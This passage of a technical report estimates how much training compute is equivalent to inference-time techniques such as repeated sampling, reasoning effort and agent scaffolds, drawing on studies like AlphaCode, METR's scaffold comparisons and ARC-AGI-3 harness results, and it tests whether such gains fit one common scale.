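| Pruning (removing parameters after training) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Many samples, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 |
| Many samples, answers costly to check | 1 | 1.45 |

From these they drew rules of thumb for language models. On most language tasks, they expected 1 to 2 OOM more inference compute to save about 1 OOM of training compute. On tasks that involve several steps of reasoning or split into easier parts, 2 to 3 OOM more inference compute might save about 2 OOM of training compute. When a program can check answers with little compute, as with code or formal proofs, 5 to 6 OOM more might save 3 to 4 OOM.

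The highest range is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson got it by extending a curve fitted to results on programming problems over twice the range of the data. They had low confidence in the result because, on an easier set of mathematics problems, extra samples eventually stopped helping even when one correct sample was enough to count a problem as solved.

They also expected techniques that work in the same way to combine badly. For instance, pruning a model and training a smaller one on more text both reduce the number of parameters, so using both should save little more than using one. For tasks whose answers are not easy to check, they put the limit for a combination at about 2 to 3 OOM. They left chain of thought out of the estimates because in 2023 a user could only turn it on or off, and plotting a curve requires several settings.

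### AlphaCode

The programming results came from AlphaCode, which Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. Each problem in a programming contest comes with a few example tests, and the judges run further, hidden tests on each submission. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem, discarded the about 99 percent that failed the example tests, and submitted at most ten of the rest. Writing more programs raised the solve rate when AlphaCode used this filter, but not when the researchers picked the ten at random from all the programs.

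The table shows the percentage of 117 validation problems that two of the models solved within ten submissions.

| Programs written per problem | 1.1 billion parameters | 8.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4 | 16.9 |
| 10,000 | 17.3 | 22.6 |
| 100,000 | 21.5 | 27.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2 | 30.1 |

By the 6ND formula, the larger model took about 17 times as much training compute as the smaller one. It also uses about eight times as much compute to write each program. The smaller model needs about 8,000 programs to match the score the larger model gets with 1,000, so it reaches that score with about 1/17 of the training compute and almost the same inference compute.

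At higher scores, the saving in training compute requires more inference compute. To match the larger model's 22.6 percent, the smaller one has to write about 25 times as many programs, which takes about three times the inference compute. To match 27.1 percent, it would need about 12 million programs and 15 times the inference compute, if its solve rate kept rising at the same pace. Li and colleagues observed that better models gain more from each tenfold increase in samples, so a small model falls further behind as both write more. These factors are rough because there are only 117 problems, each worth 0.85 points.

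A more extreme comparison is between AlphaCode's 8.7-billion-parameter model and its smallest, which has 284 million parameters. In the solve-rate curves plotted by Li and colleagues, a million programs from the small model appear to beat a thousand from the larger one. The small model took about a hundredth of the training compute. Each of its programs took one thirtieth of the compute, so generating 1,000 times as many took about 33 times the inference compute. An extra 1.5 OOM of inference compute would therefore replace 2 OOM of training compute, a better rate than in Hex.

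Davidson and colleagues estimate a CEG of about 6 for AlphaCode's methods of choosing which programs to submit, at less than twice the inference compute. The increase in compute could be this small only if the baseline already generated thousands of programs per problem. The estimate therefore measures the gain from better selection and leaves out both the gain from generating so many programs and the compute needed to do so.

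### Easy questions, hard questions and heavy use

Villalobos and Atkinson worked from other people's results, but Snell, Lee and colleagues ran a direct comparison on MATH in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), using a version of Google's PaLM 2. The model predated reasoning training and could not usefully revise its own work, so they fine-tuned it to do that. They also trained a verifier to score each step of a solution. The model could then write many solutions at once, revise one solution repeatedly, or search a tree of partial solutions.

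The best method depended on how hard the question was. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model got them right in 2,048 attempts. Repeated revision worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of separate attempts and revisions worked better on hard ones. Choosing the method by difficulty took up to four times less compute to match the usual approach of writing many solutions and picking the best. The revision model turned about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones, so Snell and colleagues used a vote or the verifier to choose among its versions.

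They then compared this model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. The larger model takes 14 times the compute both to train and to run. To make the totals equal, the smaller model can use

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times its normal compute per answer, where M is 14 and R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its life divided by the number it was trained on. If it will generate only 0.16 tokens for every training token, the saving from training is spread over few answers, and each one can take 258 times the compute. At R = 0.79 the allowance is 63 times, and at R = 22 it is 16 times.

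On easy and medium questions, or with little use, the smaller model usually did better. With heavy use, or on the hardest questions, where extra inference compute hardly helped, pretraining was generally the better use of compute. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not exchangeable one for one. The same enhancement had a CEG of more than 14 on some questions and close to 1 on others.

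Several choices favored the smaller model. Snell and colleagues gave the larger model more parameters but no more training text, so it was not compute-optimal. The larger model also had no verifier, and with ten samples it might have beaten the smaller one. The comparison left the 2,048 attempts used to judge difficulty out of the smaller model's compute, and it sorted the questions using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice.

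### Data from reasoning models

Many reasoning models come with several effort settings, which made it possible to draw the curves for chain of thought. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), produced as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined public benchmark results with estimates of training compute. For each benchmark, it grouped runs by the number of tokens they used and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

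In every half-year of releases he looked at, scores rose as models used more tokens and then flattened. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. On AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, newer models also took more tokens to reach their peak scores. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

These plateaus are weaker evidence than they look. Each group contains different models, and those that use the most tokens aren't necessarily the best, so the average can be flat even if every model would still improve with more tokens. The data also cover one run through each benchmark, so they don't show what many samples and a checker would add, as Ruiloba Portilla points out.

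When Ruiloba Portilla plotted scores against both training compute and tokens, points with similar scores formed rough L shapes. His clearest figure for the exchange rate comes from GPQA Diamond. To score 0.70, models with about ten times less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while the better-trained models needed 111,300. He calls this a difference of 1.4 OOM, but the ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 OOM, which is close to the figure for Hex. The corrected figure is still within the range of 1 to 2 OOM that Villalobos and Atkinson proposed, but nearer the bottom.

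The corrected figure is still a count of tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both groups were compute-optimal, the better-trained models would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, and inference compute would differ by a factor of only about 4.5, or 0.66 OOM. The uncertainty in training compute matters as much. Each group spans half an order of magnitude, so the real gap in training compute could be anywhere from a factor of 3 to 30, even before any error in the estimates. The models also come from different companies and years.

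Comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b avoids some of these problems, because OpenAI released both open models on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that the larger model took nine times as much compute to train. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger. Generating a token with the larger model therefore takes only about 1.4 times as much compute.

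The larger model scored higher with any number of tokens, but the benefit of thinking longer varied widely between benchmarks. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. In general the larger model gained more on harder benchmarks, which agrees with what Snell and colleagues found for hard questions. Each gain was estimated from only two effort settings, so a single noisy score could considerably change the ratio between the two models' gains.

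### Paying once or paying every time

A developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. An enhancement with a CEG of 10 that multiplies the compute per answer by 30 can therefore be well worth using on one difficult problem but far too expensive for a popular chatbot, even though its CEG is the same in both cases.

Villalobos and Atkinson noticed that running a language model once, which produces one token, takes roughly the square root of its training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP. Suppose a developer instead trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and makes up the difference with 1.5 OOM more inference compute, a factor of 32. Producing the equivalent of one token from the larger model then takes about 10^14 FLOP. The smaller model uses about a third as much compute per token as the larger one, so this is enough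 for around 100 of its own tokens.

The developer saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training and pays an extra 9.7 × 10^13 FLOP per token. The saving is used up after

$$\frac{9\times10^{24}}{9.7\times10^{13}} \approx 9\times10^{10}$$

tokens. At a thousand tokens per answer, that is about 93 million answers. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the source for a figure of about 100 billion tokens a day across the company. A service of that size would use up the saving in less than a day, and the figure predates reasoning models.

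The result depends strongly on the exchange rate:

| Extra inference compute for 1 OOM less training | Tokens until the saving is gone |
|---|---|
| 10 times (1 OOM) | 3 × 10^11 |
| 32 times (1.5 OOM) | 9 × 10^10 |
| 100 times (2 OOM) | 3 × 10^10 |

The square-root rule is also uncertain. Under the Chinchilla proportions, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have about 290 billion parameters and take 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which changes the middle row to about 5 × 10^11 tokens. Recent models are often smaller than that for their training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla found that model sizes have roughly halved every 15 months relative to the Chinchilla proportions. None of these adjustments makes the trade worthwhile for a widely used product, which can generate that many tokens within days or weeks.

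Spending more compute on each answer saves compute overall when there are only a few hard problems to solve. For AlphaCode's smallest model, with programs of up to 768 tokens, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 150,000 problems, far more than the 165 in its test set. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected the public versions of models to use little inference compute, while companies ran more capable and more expensive versions internally or for a few customers.

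The developer can also give up less than a full order of magnitude of training compute. At the break-even point of 9 × 10^10 tokens, both options take about 10^25 FLOP in total. Training with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and using 6.5 times the inference compute would take less than half of that, if the exchange rate is constant. Epoch AI derived that if α orders of magnitude of inference compute replace β orders of magnitude of training compute, total compute is lowest when training gets a share α/(α + β) and inference gets the rest. With α at 1.5 and β at 1, training should get 60 percent. The two shares are similar when the exchange rate is near 1 to 1, so Epoch AI expected developers to use comparable amounts of compute for training and inference.

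This rule works only where the curve still slopes. In a later essay on the advantages of training a model once and running many copies of it, Epoch AI notes that the exchange usually holds over a few orders of magnitude at most. Within that range, developers also trade in the opposite direction, using more compute in training so that each answer needs less. Microsoft did this with Orca, a small model trained to imitate a larger one.

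The best model to train is different if the developer knows it will answer each question many times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 small language models at equal training compute and equal inference compute. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model fills in the last word of a passage, the best model with Chinchilla proportions (20 training tokens per parameter) had 455 million parameters. The inference compute allowed it two attempts per question, and at least one was right 27 percent of the time. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, could make 27 attempts, and at least one was right 50 percent of the time.

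The smaller, heavily trained models scored higher on all eight tests, and again on the three tests where the researchers also fine-tuned the models. All the models had under a billion parameters, and many of the scores were close to zero. A model also got credit if any of its answers was right, so the comparison leaves out the difficulty of picking out the right answer. Still, the result affects the definition of the CEG, which requires compute-optimal models, because a model that is compute-optimal when it answers once can be far too large when it answers 27 times. A CEG for repeated sampling that starts from a Chinchilla-proportioned model therefore understates what a developer could get from the same training compute by planning for repeated sampling from the start.

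## Agent scaffolds

Repeated sampling uses extra compute to give a model more attempts at the same question. An agent scaffold, or harness, also calls the model many times, but between calls it runs the commands that the model writes, collects the results and controls what the model reads next. Its gains therefore come partly from extra compute and partly from functions that compute alone doesn't provide, which makes them hard to state as a multiple of training compute.

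### The parts of an agent loop

If a developer wants a model to fix a bug in a program with several hundred files, the scaffold sends the model the bug report and a description of the commands it can use. The model writes some reasoning and one command, such as a search for a function's name. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget. ReAct, a common basic design, does little more than this. Other scaffolds add separate steps for planning, storing notes or retrying after a failure.

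| Part | Compute | Information | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model writes more before acting | Nothing new | None |
| Act | Little | Nothing until a result comes back | The model can change files, run programs or use websites |
| Observe | The model reads the results | Facts from outside the model, such as an error message | None |
| Store | Extra to write notes, less to reread a long history | Keeps earlier facts and ideas within reach | None |
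| Retry | Another attempt | New only if the model learns how the last attempt failed | Another chance to act |

An agent's compute grows faster than its number of steps, because each call to the model processes the whole history. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps ends with a history of 100,000 tokens, but the model processes about 5 million in total. Providers can avoid most of this repeated work by reusing the computations for text that the model has already processed.

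*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold that gives the model only a command line, and added one part at a time. It measured the effects on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent generates a whole code repository. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files gave one of the most reliable gains, as did subagents (copies of the model that handle part of a job) designed for this kind of task. General-purpose subagents and compressing the history sometimes lowered the score. All the parts together added 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

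The file tools don't fit neatly into the table because they gave the model no new power or information. A model with a command line can already read and edit any file, and the tools made those actions easier to get right. A survey of scaffold design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), also concludes that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen commands can do nearly as well as a full agent framework.

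### What the 2023 survey could measure

Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of only one agent scaffold, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS). LATS applies tree search to actions, such as running code the model has written, and scores each action using its result and the model's own assessment and reflections on past failures.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its prompt. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-3.5's at about 2 × 10^24, so the CEG is more than 10. LATS considers five actions at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice per action, once to write it and once to reflect on it, so a search that reaches full depth makes 80 calls.

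Each GPT-3.5 call should take less compute than a GPT-4 call, which offsets part of the extra inference compute. By the square-root rule from the previous section, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about a third of the compute per token. GPT-3.5 with LATS would then use about 25 times the inference compute of GPT-4 answering once. This would replace at least 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute with 1.4 OOM of inference compute, an ordinary tradeoff by the standards of Villalobos and Atkinson.

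Some of the gain may come from feedback, though. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, left LATS out of a study of scaffolds (METR 2024) because LATS assumes that an agent can submit several answers and learn how each one did. METR's tasks allow only one submission. A model that answers once never gets this feedback, however much compute its developer used to train it.

The survey's other figure for LATS comes from HotpotQA, where a question typically requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. ReAct scored 32 and LATS scored 71. Without any scaffold, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, and it had about ten times the training compute. Assuming that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the 39-point gain corresponds to

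$$10^{39/15} \approx 400.$$

Davidson and colleagues called this estimate very uncertain because the line rests on two points. The estimate also depends heavily on the training compute of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is undisclosed. If GPT-4 had 5 times the compute of GPT-3.5, the CEG would be about 66, and if it had 20 times, about 2,400. The calculation also applies a slope from models without a scaffold to a gain between two scaffolds, although a larger model's advantage might be bigger or smaller when models can look things up.

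Davidson and colleagues had too little data to make any estimate for two other scaffolds. One of them, Tree of Thoughts, searches over partial lines of reasoning. It beat chain of thought and majority voting on three new tasks, including a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers. It visited about 70 partial solutions per puzzle and called the model about four times for each, which Davidson and colleagues thought would probably take over 100 times the compute of a single chain of thought.

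The other scaffold, Parsel, has a model break a programming problem into functions with a description and tests for each, then write several versions of every function. A program then searches for a combination that passes the tests. With five functions and eight versions of each, the model writes 40 short functions, which can be combined into 32,768 programs. Parsel solved 25.5 percent of the problems in the APPS benchmark, while AlphaCode and OpenAI's Codex model each solved at most 14.5 percent.

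For many other agents, more data would not make it possible to estimate a compute multiple. Davidson and colleagues describe one that used GPT-4 and a liquid-handling robot to synthesize chemicals. A model alone can write a recipe, but it can't carry one out, however large the model is. It always scores zero, so the formula has no value for C′.

### Comparing scaffolds with each other

Davidson and colleagues suggested two remedies. The first was to find more benchmarks like HumanEval, on which bare models can compete with agents, though they expected few subjects to have them. The second was to compare different scaffolds on the same agent benchmark. The baseline is then a model in a simple scaffold, and C′ is the training compute at which a larger model in that simple scaffold would match the smaller model in a better one. C′ is defined in this case because both models can act, but little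 data for such comparisons existed in 2023.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs many models on agent benchmarks, often with both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark, and records the cost of each run. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used its results for 18 models to compare scaffolds by price. In the strongest cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so they estimate that switching to the specialist scaffold in these cases is worth roughly two years of model progress.

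This is the comparison that Davidson and colleagues wanted, but it measures dollars spent on running models, and prices fall for several reasons besides training compute. It also depends on HAL's general-purpose scaffold, which may be a weak baseline, in which case the multiple would partly reflect that weakness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of a set of software problems in the scaffold SWE-agent and 34 percent in HAL's general one. GPT-5 solved 46 percent and 12 percent, respectively.

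A scaffold's value also varied from model to model. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialist scaffold made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, which tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web and reading files, a similar switch improved some models and made others worse. A better pretraining recipe tends to help nearly every model in much the same way, but a scaffold on GAIA would need a separate multiple for each model, and some of those multiples would be below 1.

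### Scaffolds against model generations

Researchers can also measure a scaffold's benefit by comparing it with the performance gap between two generations of models, as METR did in its 2024 study. METR gave agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 500,000 tokens for each of 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard questions with web access. Its researchers believed none of the tasks were in the models' training data.

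The simplest of the four scaffolds gave the model a command line and Python. The second used OpenAI's format for calling tools, and the third added file editing, browsing and other tools. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one.

In the simplest scaffold, the version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained completed 5 percent of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30 percent. That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's work on scaffolds then raised GPT-4's score from 30 to 38 percent, but this increase wasn't statistically significant.

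A rough CEG can be calculated by assuming that GPT-4 scored 26 points higher than GPT-3.5, like the gain from post-training, and had ten times the training compute. A gain of 8 points is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(8/26), or about 2. Even a gain of 16 points would give a multiple of only about 4. This estimate attributes the whole difference between the two models to training compute, which is probably wrong. The 8-point gain also wasn't significant, so the true multiple could be 1.

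METR gave reasons its figures could be too high or too low. It spent only a day or two prompting the pretrained GPT-4, which may exaggerate the gain from OpenAI's post-training. But its researchers could fine-tune models only through OpenAI's public service, and full access might have let them improve the agents much more. METR also ran two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold, so a developer switching from either one to METR's best scaffold would have seen a much larger gain.

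By 2026, AI companies had put far more work into scaffolds of their own. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Triframe has one copy of the model advise on strategy before each action, others propose actions, and still others rate them. METR measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

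METR compared scaffolds by resampling its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result, and METR's earlier, less thorough checks on other models hadn't found major improvements either.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's time horizons, argues that much of the improvement programmers noticed in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's own harness is almost certainly worse. METR's comparison contradicts the second claim, at least for its own tasks and the two models it tested. The first claim could still be true, because METR's agents work alone, while programmers usually check on Claude Code as it works. METR itself noted that developers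 built these products mainly for that kind of use.

Published leaderboards suggest much larger scaffold effects than METR found. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Hu and colleagues found that the best and worst scaffolds for the same model differed by up to 19.4 points. With the same scaffold, the best and worst Claude models differed by 22.8 points. However, the gap between best and worst scaffolds includes badly designed ones, whereas METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good.

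### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared and capped at 1. Later levels count for more. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

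| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (thousand dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

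The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at max effort and 45 points at high effort.

The harnesses differ only in storage, one of the five parts of an agent loop. With the Standard harness, the only thing Astra keeps from one action to the next is the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning and compacts long histories. Neither addition gives Astra new information about the game or new actions to take in it.

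OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why the harness matters. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old text raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output tokens to a sixth. Astra also needed less compute with the adapter. On the runs that succeeded with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

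Calculating a compute multiple for the adapter would require a curve of Standard-harness scores against training compute. A larger model might well match the adapter's score on the Standard harness, for instance by writing better notes, so a C′ may exist. On that harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent. But outsiders can't calculate C′ from these scores, because they don't know how much compute each model took to train or how much of the improvement came from other changes.

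Even with a known curve, the CEG would be unreliable because the adapter scores are so close to the 100 percent ceiling. On the toy S-curve from earlier in the report, going from 62.7 to 98.6 percent gives a CEG of about 300, and going from 62.7 to 99.9 percent gives about 18,000, although the two adapter scores come from the same model and harness and differ by only 1.3 points. An S-curve also fits this score poorly because the score isn't a share of correct answers. An agent that finished every level with 26 percent more actions than the human would score 63 percent, and so would one that played 63 percent of the weighted levels perfectly and failed the rest.

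It is also unclear which harness is the baseline. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and runs them that way in its own products. The Standard harness may therefore handicap Astra, in which case some of the 36 points would come from removing that handicap. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports both scores.

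Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement for a single generation.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any user of a company's service can turn on, but not harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In an earlier test by ARC Prize and Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game that its handmade harness was designed for and 0 on an unfamiliar one. A CEG calculated from the first game alone would be very large but would apply only to that game.

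### Scaffold gains in newer models

Chain of thought began as a prompt, and developers later trained models to reason that way without being prompted. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to move into models in the same way. If so, a scaffold's compute multiple should shrink with each model generation, because newer models will already do some of what the scaffold adds.

The choice of scaffold does seem to matter less for stronger models when the task is fixing software bugs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives scores for GPT-4o ranging from 23.2 to 38.8 percent depending on the scaffold, a spread of 15.6 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores ranged from 73.2 to 77.6 percent, a spread of 4.4 points. The Claude range combines two versions of the model, so the scaffolds' own contribution may be even smaller. Scores being closer to the ceiling doesn't fully explain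 the smaller spread, because the odds of success roughly doubled from the worst scaffold to the best with GPT-4o but rose by only about a quarter with the Claude models. Hu and colleagues found the same trend on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where the OpenHands scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model.

The pattern reversed when Hu and colleagues tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on more open-ended tasks, such as generating a whole code repository. On these tasks, only the stronger models could reliably use OpenCode, a scaffold with many more features than mini-SWE-agent. The extra features seem to help weak models with familiar jobs like fixing a bug, but weak models can't manage them on large jobs.

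Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds: ReAct; one that split planning, acting and reviewing between three roles; and one that wrote a full plan before acting. One of his predictions, written down in advance, was that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. On the easier questions, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model tested, by 23 points and GPT-5.5's by 4. On the harder questions, it changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, more than any other model's, and Starace rejected his prediction.

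That figure of 28 excludes runs affected by a software defect, most of which used the two structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. The ReAct agent also had a web browser while the others had a search tool, so part of the gap may come from the tools instead of the planning. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, as did Hu and colleagues. Reasoning training teaches models to plan and check their work, so neither study is a good test of whether newer models have absorbed these steps.

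Newer models can also depend more on a particular scaffold. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that involve several languages, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 79.7 percent of tasks when run in Claude Code and 61.2 percent in Codex. The newer Opus 4.8 completed 92.3 and 69.8 percent, so the gap grew from 18.5 to 22.5 points. The score of Zhipu's GLM-5.1 varied by less than a point across the four scaffolds tested.

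One explanation is that developers train a model inside their own scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could do this with Claude Code while also adapting Claude Code to Claude, although their data can't confirm it. There is clearer evidence from OpenAI, which states in its account of ARC-AGI-3 that its models learn to work with retained reasoning. Such training would let a model take over the scaffold's planning but make it rely more on the scaffold's tools and memory. METR found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct, which doesn't fit this explanation, but METR used different tasks and an older model.

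An average score can also hide what a scaffold changes. *Elicitation or Expansion* (2026) distinguishes scaffolds that make a model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve from those that let it solve new tasks. In one case, an optimized harness raised the average success rate on a single attempt, but the agent was less able to solve the harder problems than it was with the original harness. A CEG based on the average would count that as a gain at every level of difficulty.

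Scaffolds may also help by lowering cost rather than raising accuracy. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which reviews the dispute, cites a study by Park and colleagues in which accuracy depended mostly on the model, while the choice of harness changed the cost by up to a factor of 2.6. The CEG doesn't include these savings because it is defined by the score.

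## Whether the multiples behave like one scale

Davidson and colleagues calculated each compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for one test and one size of model. A single number, such as "ten times the training compute", describes an enhancement accurately only if the enhancement changes every score, at every model size, exactly as that increase in training compute would.

### The common-scale assumption

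Let f_i(C) be the score on task i of an unenhanced model trained with compute C. The common-scale assumption is that the enhanced model scores

$$s_i(C) = f_i(g\,C)$$

on every task i and at every C, with one number g for each enhancement.

The curves f_i can differ from task to task. An enhancement that adds 30 points on one test and 2 on another fits the assumption if ten times the pretraining compute would also have added 30 and 2. The assumption fails if g depends on the task or on C. For the retrieval system RETRO, g seems to depend on the task but not on C. Its gain on web text stayed close to tenfold across model sizes, but it gained almost nothing on article summaries.

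Multiplying the gains from several enhancements requires a further assumption. If enhancement A is worth g_A and enhancement B is worth g_B, a model with both must score f_i(g_A g_B C). Even if A and B each fit the earlier assumption alone, this holds only if B is worth as much to a model that already has A as to one that doesn't.

Whether an enhancement has the same compute multiple, g, on every task can be checked without knowing any model's training compute. Plotting the scores of unenhanced models from one family on two tests, one on each axis, gives a curve along which compute increases. If g is the same on both tests, an enhanced model lies further along this curve, because it has exactly the scores of a larger unenhanced model. An enhanced model off the curve has a mix of skills that more pretraining of the same kind would not have produced at any scale.

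A weaker claim is that models can be placed on one capability scale, without reference to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assigns each model a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, much as exam boards do to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index, and models the expected score on each benchmark as an S-curve function of the model's index value. Scores could fit these curves well even if no enhancement were equivalent to a fixed multiple of training compute.

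### Two meanings of "a new dimension"

An enhancement can make the score depend on a second input, usually inference compute, as well as on training compute. It can also give a model a different mix of skills, so that no single amount of pretraining matches it on all tasks. Either effect can occur without the other.

Tree search in the board game Hex adds a second input but can still act like a multiple of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted playing strength as a sum of two S-curves, one in training compute C and one in M, the number of positions searched per move:

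$$\text{Elo} = E + \sigma_1(\log_{10} C) + \sigma_2(\log_{10} M).$$

In its middle part, the first curve is nearly a straight line with some slope s. There, a search of M positions adds the same Elo as multiplying training compute by

$$g(M) = 10^{\,\sigma_2(\log_{10} M)/s},$$

and C does not appear in this expression. A search of a given size is therefore worth the same multiple to a weak player as to a middling one. Near perfect play the first curve flattens, s approaches zero and the multiple grows without limit.

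Fine-tuning a model on mathematical text, by contrast, leaves the inference compute per token unchanged but may improve the model far more at mathematics than at anything else. Toolformer similarly made large gains on facts, arithmetic and dates but none on translation.

### Minerva on four tests

Google's Minerva is the best documented example, because the unenhanced PaLM models came in three sizes and were given the same tests. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, continued training each PaLM model on mathematical web pages and scientific preprints, keeping the formulas that text cleaning often strips out. They then tested the models with and without majority voting. OCWCourses is a set of 272 undergraduate science problems from MIT's online courses, and MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The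 table shows scores in percent.

| Model | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 22.0 |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4 | 5.9 | 33.0 | 39.1 |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8 | 7.1 | 56.5 | 58.7 |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1 | 7.7 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Minerva 8B with voting | 25.4 | 12.5 | 28.4 | 43.4 |

On MATH, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so fine-tuning helped more than a 67-fold increase in training compute would have. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the same Minerva did worse than the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, so fine-tuning helped less than a roughly 8-fold increase would have. No single multiple can therefore describe the gain on all three benchmarks. This conclusion requires no fitted curve, only the assumption that PaLM's scores rise with compute.

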